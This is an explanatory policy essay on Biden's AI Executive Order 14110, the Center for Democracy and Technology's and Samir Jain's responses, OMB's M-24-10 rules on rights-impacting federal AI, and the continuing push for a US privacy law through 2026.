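# Samir Jain and the Center for Democracy and Technology on Executive Order 14110

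## The order and CDT's first response

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his main directive on artificial intelligence. Donald Trump repealed it in January 2025, and the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* attacked the decision the same day. Most of the order instructed federal agencies to write guidance and assess risks by set deadlines. A small part put duties directly on companies. A president uses an executive order, which is not a statute, to direct the executive branch within powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and a successor can withdraw it with a signature.

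The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. It was 28 years old when its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens (2023), introduced it to a Senate forum in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, six days before the signing of Executive Order 14110. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, leads its policy advocacy, according to *Samir Jain*, a profile by the technology think tank ITIF. A profile by the online safety group FOSI, also titled *Samir Jain*, lists his earlier posts at the Justice Department and as senior director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council.

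### Instructions to agencies, and a few duties on companies

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It opens with eight principles: AI must be safe and secure; the country should promote innovation and competition; workers should share in the gains; AI policy must advance equity and civil rights; and the government should protect consumers, protect privacy and civil liberties, manage the risks of its own AI, and lead abroad. Agencies had to follow these "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which leaves them a lot of room. Biden also left independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, out of the order's definition of an agency. The part on critical infrastructure merely encourages them to contribute.

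The specific tasks were firmer because they had deadlines. An official told reporters before the signing that these ranged from 90 to 365 days, with the earliest for safety and security, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). Some tasks depended on earlier ones. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or parts of those guidelines mandatory. If everyone used all the time allowed, the second deadline would fall just before Christmas 2024, four weeks before the end of Biden's term.

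Biden relied on two older statutes to impose duties on companies. One was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Under it, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behavior.

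Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirements covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the general threshold.

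Under these reporting duties, a company had to hand over its red-team results but didn't have to reach any particular score. The press coverage blurred this a little. The Associated Press story said NIST would create standards "to ensure AI tools are safe and secure before public release", while the order calls for NIST guidelines and best practices intended to encourage industry to agree on its own standards.

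The other statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden notified the Speaker of the House the same day that he was relying on it, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). He wanted American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, but Commerce first had to propose regulations. By the end of January 2024, developers were reporting to Commerce under the Defense Production Act and the cloud rule had been proposed, according to the law firm Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024).

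### How an instruction became M-24-10

The order's approach to the government's own use of AI shows how the rest of the order was supposed to work. Biden couldn't write detailed rules for every agency into the order itself, so he gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, 150 days to issue guidance. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* quotes the order's requirement that this guidance include "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

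On 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released a draft memo setting policy for the whole federal government. The public had a formal chance to comment on the memo, which it had not had with the order, as JD Supra's *OMB Memorandum on AI Executive Order* pointed out. OMB's request for comments appeared in the Federal Register on 3 November, according to the World Privacy Forum's *WPF comments to OMB regarding its Draft Memorandum*, and the comment period closed 32 days later, on 5 December.

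OMB received more than 250 comments, its director of AI, Conrad Stosz, told the trade publication MeriTalk. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund were among the groups that filed, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024). CDT filed on the last day. Its *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023) run to 24 pages and address OMB's numbered questions. CDT praised OMB's leadership and called the draft's safeguards essential to carrying out the order's principles. It also wanted OMB to issue further guidance quickly because it believed agencies would otherwise struggle to interpret the memo consistently.

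In January 2024, after the comment window closed, CDT published *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use*. Its footnotes cite CDT's own comments and those of other groups, including the ACLU and the Center for American Progress.

OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, exactly 150 days after the order, as Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) noted. Agencies now had binding instructions to carry out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the guidance, but its *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) cautioned that the real effect would depend on what agencies did with it.

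That caution applies to the order as a whole. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due that year, more than one hundred of them, on schedule. That is an impressive record, but many of those actions consisted of producing a plan, a report or guidance, which an agency can do on time without changing how it treats anybody.

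### CDT's first verdict

Earlier in 2023, CDT and eight other organizations, including the NAACP and Public Citizen, had sent the White House a letter about the coming order. The Center for American Progress' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public* summarizes the letter. The groups asked Biden to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles his administration had published in 2022, binding on federal agencies, their contractors and recipients of federal grants. Givens argued that rules for the government's own AI would also serve as a model for the private sector.

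They got part of what they asked for. The order mentions the Blueprint only as an earlier step to build on. OMB then put key elements of the Blueprint into the draft memo's required practices, which CDT welcomed in its December comments. The draft memo didn't cover federal grants, so CDT asked again for them to be included.

On the day of the signing, CDT posted a tweet calling the order "a new milestone" in the administration's work on safe and trustworthy AI. The White House (2023) reprinted it the next day in a long collection of praise. The tweet deserves little weight because it was mainly an announcement, and CDT wrote it before the full text of the order came out that evening, with a link to the White House fact sheet.

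The White House's collection also needs careful handling. It quotes Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, calling the order "a critical step" against algorithmic discrimination. It omits the next sentence of his statement, as published by the Lawyers' Committee, which says that protections must also cover harmful uses of AI by law enforcement.

The radio program Marketplace interviewed Givens about the order, according to CDT's *November Newsletter*. Scott Harris of Between the Lines interviewed Jain about it in *Biden Executive Order Proposes Government Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Harris introduced the interview by describing CDT's goal that government regulation of AI should advance the public interest.

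Jain was more pointed with a trade publication the day after the signing. "By definition, an executive order is somewhat limited," he said in Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*, adding that Congress had room to act and that it was important for it to do so. Days before the order, CDT's *U.S. Newsletter* had reported that the organization was urging Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law as a foundation for governing AI. Jain made the same case to the Senate on 8 November.

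Jain's point about the limits of executive orders was close to a consensus. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer made the same point in a Law360 article that the law firm Crowell & Moring republished as *What to Know About the White House's Sweeping AI Directive*. Robert Weissman, president of Public Citizen, called the order vital but "only a first step" in Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step*. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* welcomed the order and asked for a privacy law in its title. Biden also used the signing to press Congress for legislation. Jain's remark is therefore hard to read as a rebuke, since he was describing a limit that Biden accepted.

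### The watermarking example

Watermarking illustrates where the limit lay. The order defines it as embedding information, usually hard to remove, in AI output so that people can later check whether the output is authentic or where it came from. An Associated Press story described Biden's priority as labeling "anything produced by AI". In it, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

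The president could order much less than that. Under the order, the Commerce Department would develop guidance on labeling and watermarking AI-generated content. Digiday illustrated Jain's point by noting that the department couldn't require companies to follow any standard. It added that the administration could review how agencies buy personal information from data brokers but couldn't force the brokers to change their practices.

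Congress could have closed that gap by passing the AI Labeling Act, a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy that would have required producers of AI content to give a "clear and conspicuous notice". *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) listed it among that month's new legislation. But a legal requirement to watermark content would be no use if anyone could remove the watermark. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told Axios that methods for tasks such as detecting AI content didn't exist yet and needed more research.

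Jain's qualifier "somewhat" is justified. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, went further, saying the order's impact was limited to agencies leading by example through procurement and research. That claim is too strong, because although government purchasing can move a market, the order also used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty on private companies, whether or not they sold anything to the government. The fair reading is that Biden could make companies disclose things where an old statute allowed it, but had no comparable statute he could use to require labels.

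### Police use and "red tape"

Patlan and Lau found that other civil society groups were also mostly positive but warned that more work remained. The sharpest warnings concerned the police. Caitlin Seeley George (2023), of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought it unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly where law enforcement uses AI. Progressive Hub reported that her group also worried agencies might do the bare minimum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told the Associated Press that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, had been one of the hardest problems inside the government. Facial recognition performs unevenly across racial groups and has led to mistaken arrests.

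CDT shared at least some of this concern. Its December comments asked OMB to amend the draft memo to cover immigration enforcement more explicitly, a narrower request than Hewitt's call for protections in every area of life that AI touches.

The main opponent on the other side was NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, told Axios that Biden's "AI red tape wish list" would keep new companies out of the market. The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice preferred better enforcement of existing laws. Axios noted that some of NetChoice's largest members belonged to other industry groups that had welcomed the order. Senator Ted Cruz called the order a retreat from American leadership.

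Szabo's complaint is hard to reconcile with what the order required of companies in October 2023. A start-up that trained an ordinary model below the computing threshold and did not own a giant computing cluster did not have to report to Commerce under the Defense Production Act. His case was stronger about the future, since the commerce secretary could change the thresholds and agencies could eventually make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) reports that by the end of November several industry associations were making a more practical objection, that the timelines for public feedback were too short. This objection had some merit, given the 32-day comment period for the draft memo.

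## Privacy and Jain's case for legislation

Jain was thinking mainly of privacy when he said that Congress had room to act. The order's privacy section gives instructions to OMB, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, but it does not set rules for what personal data companies may collect.

### What the order did about personal data

The section starts with data that agencies buy. Data brokers gather personal information from many sources and sell it, including to federal agencies. The White House called any information on sale about a person or group, including the location of their devices, "commercially available information." OMB had to identify what agencies were buying, including through contractors, and review their standards for handling data that identified individuals. These requirements applied to OMB and would bind agencies only if OMB went on to write guidance.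 The review had no deadline, excluded data used for national security and didn't stop any purchases.

Biden also gave OMB 180 days to ask the public how privacy impact assessments could better address risks that AI makes worse. In these assessments, agencies analyze how a system handles personal information, what the risks are and how they will reduce them. OMB issued the request on 30 January 2024, almost three months early, according to Inside Global Tech's *OMB Publishes Request for Information on Agency Privacy Impact Assessments* (2024). The request was OMB's only firm duty. Any revision depended on what OMB then thought "necessary and appropriate", and it would apply to federal agencies, not to retailers or app developers.

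The rest of the section supports privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce the privacy risk of processing data. Examples include computing on encrypted data and replacing real records with synthetic ones. The order singles out differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that results describe a group but reveal very little about any one member.

Differential privacy's mathematical guarantee compares two datasets that differ by one person's record. Any result can be at most e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.11, so one person's record barely changes the likelihood of any result. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε, and it made sense for Biden to give NIST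 a year to write guidelines on how agencies should evaluate such guarantees. The National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on these tools, but companies did not have to use the results.

### Jain's argument to the Senate

On 8 November 2023, nine days after the order was signed, Jain took part in a session on privacy and liability at the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI. *Statement of Samir Jain* (Jain, 2023) does not mention the order. In it, he mainly asked Congress for a law that would move the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to the companies that profit from their data. He preferred a comprehensive privacy law but would accept the same protections in an AI bill.

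Jain's first premise is that AI gives companies a reason to collect data beyond targeted advertising, because they now also want large training sets. His example is Clearview AI, which collected billions of images of faces online and built a system that can identify almost anyone. Large stores of training data also attract hackers and foreign governments.

He then argues that AI makes later uses of data more harmful. Companies use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and such systems have discriminated based on inferences from personal data. Chatbots can memorize personal details in their training data and repeat them to strangers. People also tell chatbots more about their health and money than they would type into a search box.

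Under the usual American approach to privacy, "notice and consent", a company may do roughly what its privacy policy describes once the user has agreed. Jain calls this a "fiction" because people don't read the policies. In *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*, given to a House subcommittee the following April, Jain (2024) said it would take hundreds of hours to read every policy a person encounters in a year, and that the only alternative to accepting is often to go without the service. Relying on consent may also skew AI training data if some groups opt out more than others.

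Jain wanted legislation to put duties on companies, chiefly data minimization, which means collecting and processing only the data needed to provide the product or service. He also wanted stronger protection for sensitive data such as biometrics and location, a ban on discriminatory uses of data, and a national registry of data brokers through which people could request deletion. Developers themselves would have to reduce the privacy risks of training data, for instance by leaving out sources full of identifiable information.

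Jain also thought developers should test their models. He gave the example of a model that recommends HIV treatments. In a "membership inference" attack, someone could work out that a particular person's record was probably in the training data, and infer that the person has HIV. Differential privacy limits this kind of attack by making the output nearly the same with or without any one record. Jain recommended it and asked Congress to ensure that federal research advanced such methods. Biden had just ordered some of that research, but Jain also wanted Congress to consider requiring developers to take these steps, particularly in health and finance.

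### From a search to an inference

One of Jain's examples shows how little the order could do to protect privacy. A woman looks up weight loss online, and the company records her search. An AI system flags her as a likely customer and targets her with ads for extreme diets or harmful drugs. She and the company may both be unaware of how that happened. The order's privacy section doesn't apply at any of these steps. Existing consumer law can hold the company to its own promises, but those promises may restrict it very little.

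Now suppose the company sells her profile to a broker, and a federal agency buys it. The order applies only at this point, after the company has already made the inference and sold it. OMB's review should identify the purchase, and a privacy impact assessment might examine the system that stores the profile. If the agency used AI to decide whether she qualified for a benefit, OMB's rules for rights-impacting AI would also apply.

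Only a statute could intervene earlier. Under data minimization, the company could use her search to return results, but would need another justification to keep it for a profile. Jain's proposal offers less complete protection from targeted advertising. He asked for a ban covering known minors and a right for others to opt out, which again leaves an adult to protect herself.

The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan draft bill that Jain backed in 2024, would have limited companies to data that was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to a requested service or to a list of permitted purposes. But as Jain told the subcommittee, it completely exempted government bodies and their service providers. A broker working for an agency as a service provider would have been exempt for that work, and the order only had OMB review the agency's side of the deal. Jain asked Congress to cover those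 providers.

### Castro's case against a law for AI

Daniel Castro (2023), a vice president of ITIF, told the same forum that AI raises no fundamentally new privacy concerns, though it may worsen some old ones. Data breaches, workplace monitoring and doctored photographs all predate AI. He warned of a "technology panic cycle", in which critics exaggerate the risks of a new technology and the fear fades when most of the predicted harm doesn't occur. He argued that Congress should therefore reject privacy rules written only for AI and pass a general law, with a right to opt out of data collection and a single national standard in place of state laws.

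A general law was also Jain's first choice, and one of his best examples supports Castro's argument. Xerox found that employees who lived far from work were more likely to quit, but chose not to screen applicants by commuting time because that would have disadvantaged people from poorer neighborhoods. Jain's source dates from 2014, and the discrimination would have come from a simple correlation, which a law limited to AI could easily miss.

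Jain and Castro disagree most over the opt-out, and Jain has the better argument. Castro noted that AI can detect rare genetic conditions from a picture of a child's face. A parent who doesn't know that a photograph contains medical information can't make a sensible decision about opting out. Castro also compared worries about AI leaks to early worries about search engines, and said the real problem is that the personal information is public. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to collect and publish less, which is the purpose of data minimization. His panic cycle is a useful caution about forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a given harm is real.

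Jain asserted that a privacy law "will not curb AI innovation" but offered no evidence about the burden it would impose. A rule that restricts how companies reuse data must stop some useful projects along with the harmful ones. He also accepted that training data has to be representative, which may require some of the sensitive information he wanted developers to leave out.

Castro would focus liability on the operators who deploy a system, because a developer can't foresee every use. Jain thought responsibility should depend partly on who was best placed to prevent the harm. Jain's approach suits the HIV model better, because a clinic using the model may have no way to fix a weakness that arose in training.

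### CDT's requests to OMB

While Congress considered legislation, CDT sought stronger privacy protections under the order. On 1 April, CDT (2024) answered OMB's questions about privacy impact assessments and applied the idea of data minimization to the government itself. Under OMB policy, agencies were already supposed to limit personal information to the minimum they needed. CDT wanted each assessment to examine whether the agency was doing so, including in the datasets used to train AI.

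CDT also argued that privacy assessments covered too little. AI can sometimes identify people by combining details that look anonymous, such as a ZIP code and demographic data, so CDT wanted agencies to check for risky combinations. It also asked agencies to update their assessments as systems changed, and to publish each system's privacy and AI assessments together in one public repository. These changes were mostly administrative, but the repository would have let outsiders compare agencies without searching dozens of websites.

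OMB (2024) did not ask for comments on purchased data until 16 October, almost a year after the signing, and gave the public until 16 December to respond. That day, CDT (2024) urged agencies to avoid buying personal data from brokers, even where it could improve a public service, because the money supports a harmful trade. Its firmest demand was that police and intelligence agencies should not buy data they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to obtain. In April, Jain had urged the House to pass a bill to that effect. If OMB wouldn't go that far, CDT wanted these agencies at least to publish what they bought, from whom, at what price and about how many Americans.

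CDT proposed that other agencies publish inventories of the data they purchase, tell people when that data is informing a decision about them, and let them correct it. In its filing, CDT gives the example of someone who fixes an error in a credit report after an agency has bought a copy. Unless the agency checks for updates, it will judge that person using the uncorrected report.

These requests were sensible but came very late, with five weeks left in Biden's term. OMB does not appear to have issued new guidance based on either consultation before the order was repealed. The demand about warrants also went well beyond the order, whose review excluded data used for national security.

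### Congress still has not passed a privacy law

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by a large margin in 2022, but the bill never got a floor vote. The 2024 draft that Jain supported did not become law either.

House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and it would require consent for processing sensitive data. It would also override related state laws and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The bill is close to what Castro wanted in 2023, and he endorsed it in a statement from ITIF (2026).

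CDT opposed the bill as drafted. Eric Null, who directs CDT's privacy work, objected in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (2026) that it limits companies only to the purposes they disclose, usually in a privacy policy. Jain wanted to limit them to what the service needs. Under the bill, the company in the weight-loss example could generally keep the search if it listed advertising among its purposes, unless the search counted as sensitive. Null also argued that an exemption for "internal research" to improve products would cover AI training.

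ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal* (2026) replied that 21 states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, had passed laws with similar provisions. This is good evidence that such a bill can win votes, but it doesn't show that those laws protect people well.

At a House hearing on 3 June, Democrats attacked the override of state laws and the loose limits on collection, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Some Republicans also raised doubts. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes". Jain had made much the same point about consent to the Senate.

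Narrower proposals have continued alongside it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that House leaders agreed later in June on a children's online safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions. The Federal Data Stewardship Act, introduced on 3 December, concerns the administration's own handling of Americans' personal data, according to Congresswoman April McClain Delaney's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

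## Safeguards for federal AI that affects people's rights

The order did little about the data that companies collect, but Biden had far more control over how his own agencies used AI. An agency might, for example, use AI to score benefit claims and show each score to a caseworker, who then approves or denies the claim. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed both versions of the rules for such systems. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft memo, proposed a set of minimum practices. Young (2024) revised them in M-24-10, which has the same title.

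CDT (2023) praised most of these practices and asked for changes to several. OMB explained why it accepted or refused many of the public's requests in a response published with M-24-10, its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB counted 208 written submissions, fewer than the 250 or more its AI director had mentioned to MeriTalk.

### Which systems count

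Under the draft, an agency would first decide whether its AI was rights-impacting, meaning that its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if it could endanger life, health, the environment or critical infrastructure, as software that controls a dam could. The draft required agencies to assess, test and monitor both kinds. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for discrimination, notify people about harmful decisions, and offer ways to appeal or opt out.

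OMB listed uses of AI that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including decisions about eligibility for government benefits. A system used to decide benefits claims would therefore count as rights-impacting unless the agency's Chief AI Officer assessed that particular system and documented why it shouldn't.

CDT called OMB's list of risky uses effective and asked OMB not to remove anything from it. It worried more about risky uses missing from the list, because people are bad at spotting them. In one study it cited, graduate-level computer scientists misjudged whom an AI system put at risk and why. NASA's inspector general had also found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. CDT wanted OMB to give agencies examples, review the list regularly with public input, set up a working group across agencies and name a contact for questions.

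OMB moved the list to an appendix to make it easier to update, but saw no need to promise reviews, since the law already required periodic updates to the memo. It also planned to share templates and lessons through a council of agencies. Despite CDT's request, OMB dropped a few uses from the list, including virtual reality training at work and responses to insider threats.

OMB made a more important change that CDT had not requested. After some commenters complained that the definitions covered harmless uses, it narrowed "a basis" to "a principal basis". The agency could now argue that its caseworkers rely mainly on the claimant's documents and that the score is secondary. It would have to make that argument in writing and normally publish a summary if the use was on the list. That rule did not require it to publish anything if it reached the same conclusion about an unlisted use, the kind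 CDT expected agencies to misjudge.

### Justifying the use of AI

The agency then had to complete an impact assessment documenting the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

CDT supported this demand for evidence but wanted agencies to compare AI with options that don't use it. For example, an AI system might cut the wait for a decision from eight weeks to six, while a shorter form might cut it to four. CDT also thought the comparison would help claimants, whom the agency had to consult, judge whether the agency should keep the system.

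OMB replied that the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task, and that the final version kept this language. The final wording is closer to CDT's request than that reply suggests. The draft required agencies to show that AI was "a good fit", but in M-24-10 Young asked them to show that it was "better suited" than "alternative strategies".

Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights* welcomed this as a requirement to explain the choice of AI over alternatives. That reading is a little generous, because the comparison appears only in a sentence about qualitative analysis, which agencies use when they can't quantify the benefit. An agency with a good figure for time saved could argue that it didn't have to compare AI with the alternatives.

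### Testing for bias without the data

The draft also required the agency to test whether the system performed significantly differently across demographic groups. To run that test, the agency has to know each claimant's group, and often it doesn't. CDT cited a review of 25 agencies' racial equity plans, in which 21 agencies called their lack of demographic data a barrier. Some officials may not want the data. According to testimony in a Government Accountability Office report, employees "prefer to remain unaware" of bias because they consider it legally safest.

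CDT relayed several proposals from Stanford researchers. OMB could interpret the Paperwork Reduction Act, which controls how agencies survey the public, in a way that lets them collect demographic data faster. It could treat bias assessments as exempt statistical research under the Privacy Act. It could also tell agencies how to keep the data from being used for anything else.

CDT also asked for advice on estimating the missing data. One method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, infers race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with a claimant's surname belong to group X and 40% to group Y, but members of Y are three times as likely to live in her neighborhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for X and 0.4 × 3 for Y, so the method gives a two-thirds chance that she belongs to Y. CDT acknowledged that such estimates can overstate or understate a disparity, though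 they still help show its direction. It also saw compelling reasons not to infer some characteristics, such as religion or sexual orientation. Where an agency had no usable data, CDT wanted staff to check the system's inputs by hand for obvious proxies.

OMB ruled the proposals on the two statutes outside the memo's scope. Some commenters had opposed collecting more demographic data because of data minimization, which CDT itself champions in privacy law. OMB settled on steps that agencies could take with data they already had. Agencies had to document any use of data about protected groups and check whether other attributes could act as proxies.

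M-24-10 still required agencies to assess disparities across demographic groups, but agencies without demographic data got no new means of doing so. This was probably the weakest point in the final rules, and CDT had warned about it.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

CDT also suggested requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm". It relied on a paper by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that an equally accurate but less discriminatory alternative "almost always exists". CDT said the search usually costs little because developers already compare several models before choosing one.

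Here is an invented example. An agency has two equally accurate models for screening claims.

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |

The ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. If the agency tests only Model A, it will never learn that Model B exists. A search requires the agency or its vendor to build several candidate models, for example by changing the inputs or the cutoff score, and to measure accuracy and disparities for each. The agency would then choose Model B or have a good reason not to.

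The agency would have to compare wrongful denials and wrongful approvals within each group to judge whether either model discriminates, because the ratio of approval rates is not enough. Model A's approval rates would match the share of each group that qualifies if 60% of the first group and 42% of the second do. Model B, despite its ratio of 0.86, could still reject many people in the second group who qualify while approving others who don't. Federal hiring guidelines have used a ratio of 0.80 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, but OMB set no threshold in either version of the memo.

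Two equally accurate models can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. With 1,000 claims from each group, Model A approves 1,020 in total and Model B approves 1,080. If both make the same number of mistakes, B makes 30 more wrongful approvals and 30 fewer wrongful denials. Many people would gladly accept that trade in a benefits program, but it is a policy decision that the agency should make openly.

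OMB did not include the search in M-24-10 and did not explain why in its response to comments. Young required agencies to look for disparities in a model's performance, such as its accuracy, and to mitigate those that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. An agency whose Model A was equally accurate for both groups could plausibly comply without ever looking for Model B. CDT's proposal would have fixed this with little extra work, at least where the agency had the demographic data to compare models.

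### When the agency denies a claim

CDT praised the requirements for notice, human review and opt-outs in OMB's draft memo, but OMB changed all three in the final version, M-24-10. The draft required agencies to notify people, where practicable, when AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about them. M-24-10 dropped "where practicable" but required notice only when using AI "results in an adverse decision or action". That made the duty firmer but narrower, since an agency could say that a caseworker, rather than an AI score, had caused a denial.

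The claimant could then ask a person to reconsider the decision, through an existing appeals process if the agency had one. OMB qualified this with "where practicable". It also let agencies refuse an opt-out when they used AI solely to detect fraud, so a claimant could ask for a human instead of the eligibility score but not instead of a fraud check, which can also stop a payment. The agency would still have to tell her if the fraud system led to a decision against her.

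M-24-10 created no rights for the public. A claimant who never received her notice would have to rely on some other law.

### Waivers

An agency that failed to complete the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system. OMB had postponed the deadline from 1 August because many commenters thought that date was too early. OMB could also grant an extension of up to a year.

A Chief AI Officer could also waive one or more practices for a system if following them would, on balance, increase the risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work.

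CDT warned that, without further checks, waivers would encourage agencies to skip the safeguards. It wanted a strong presumption against waivers, with bulk waivers for groups of similar systems allowed only in extraordinary circumstances. It cited as models the courts, which have stopped agencies from skipping the usual rulemaking steps merely by asserting an emergency or citing their own efficiency goals, and the Federal Communications Commission, which exempts a telecom company from a rule only if the request meets three legal tests.

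CDT wrote as if OMB would grant the waivers, but under the draft the agency's own Chief AI Officer granted them and reported them to OMB within 30 days. The comparison with the Commission is therefore inexact, because the Commission judges requests from companies it regulates. The difference strengthens CDT's case, though, because nobody outside the agency had to approve a waiver.

OMB kept both grounds for a waiver and added no presumption against granting one, but it responded to the criticism with more transparency. Chief AI Officers could not delegate the decision, had to certify each year that every waiver was still valid, and had to publish a summary of each one with its justification where the law allowed. The annual certification was an improvement on the draft, which let a waiver last as long as the system did unless conditions changed significantly, but the official who granted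 a waiver would still review it.

The Brennan Center (2024) complained that agencies had "expansive discretion" to waive or opt out of the practices. CDT's first reaction was milder. Ridhi Shetty, a CDT policy counsel, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that OMB had stressed how important it was for the public to understand the systems that affect them. She thought it was unclear what checks would apply when agencies sought waivers from disclosing their use of AI. She saw the policies as a minimum and hoped later revisions would be clearer.

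On a related exemption, CDT had asked OMB to apply the minimum practices to research on human subjects, but M-24-10 exempts basic and applied research unless the agency is developing a particular AI application for itself.

### Housing, immigration and unions

These steps applied only to AI uses the memo covered, and CDT named three gaps. The first was federal grants. Local housing authorities had used safety grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy surveillance cameras, many with face recognition. They used the cameras to watch tenants, catch lease violations and evict people. CDT wanted Chief AI Officers to manage the risks of the AI their agencies fund as well as the AI they use.

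OMB refused because the order and the underlying statutes concern agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting conditions for grants. It accepted CDT's separate request to list the monitoring of public housing tenants as rights-impacting, but the listing applies only when a federal agency does the monitoring. It doesn't cover the cameras, which local authorities used with federal money. The ACLU made the same complaint about state agencies that receive federal funds.

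CDT was concerned that the draft's items on policing and immigration did not clearly cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigations of civil violations. According to a report CDT cited, ICE had used face recognition on the driver's license photos of one in three American adults. CDT asked OMB to explicitly list such uses, along with the use of data from credit bureaus.

OMB added migration forecasts to the list, along with identifying people in public spaces by their faces or other biometrics. It did not mention credit bureaus. It put license plate readers and most biometric identification under the heading "in law enforcement contexts", without saying whether that includes civil immigration cases. A search of driver's license photos for a civil immigration case could therefore fall outside the list, though it might meet the general definition of rights-impacting AI.

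CDT also wanted the list to name AI that targets union membership or workplace organizing, but OMB did not add it. In its response, OMB discussed consulting federal unions about AI but did not directly address this request. It may have thought the list's item on workplace surveillance was enough, since it generally declined to add uses that the list already covered.

### What other groups asked for, and national security

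CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, a joint list from January 2024, summarizes requests from nine organizations and credits each one to the groups that made it. The ACLU asked OMB to make clear that law enforcement and immigration agencies could not use exceptions for national security systems to avoid the rules. The ACLU, the Brennan Center, EPIC and the Legal Defense Fund also asked OMB to reconsider the exemptions for intelligence agencies and for systems that serve both security and civilian purposes. CDT published these requests, but the list does not credit it with making them.

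Only EPIC sought outright bans on uses such as emotion recognition and social scoring, and only the Brennan Center wanted an outside body to oversee agencies' use of AI. Data & Society, a research institute, was more successful. It asked OMB to delete "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult affected groups, and OMB did.

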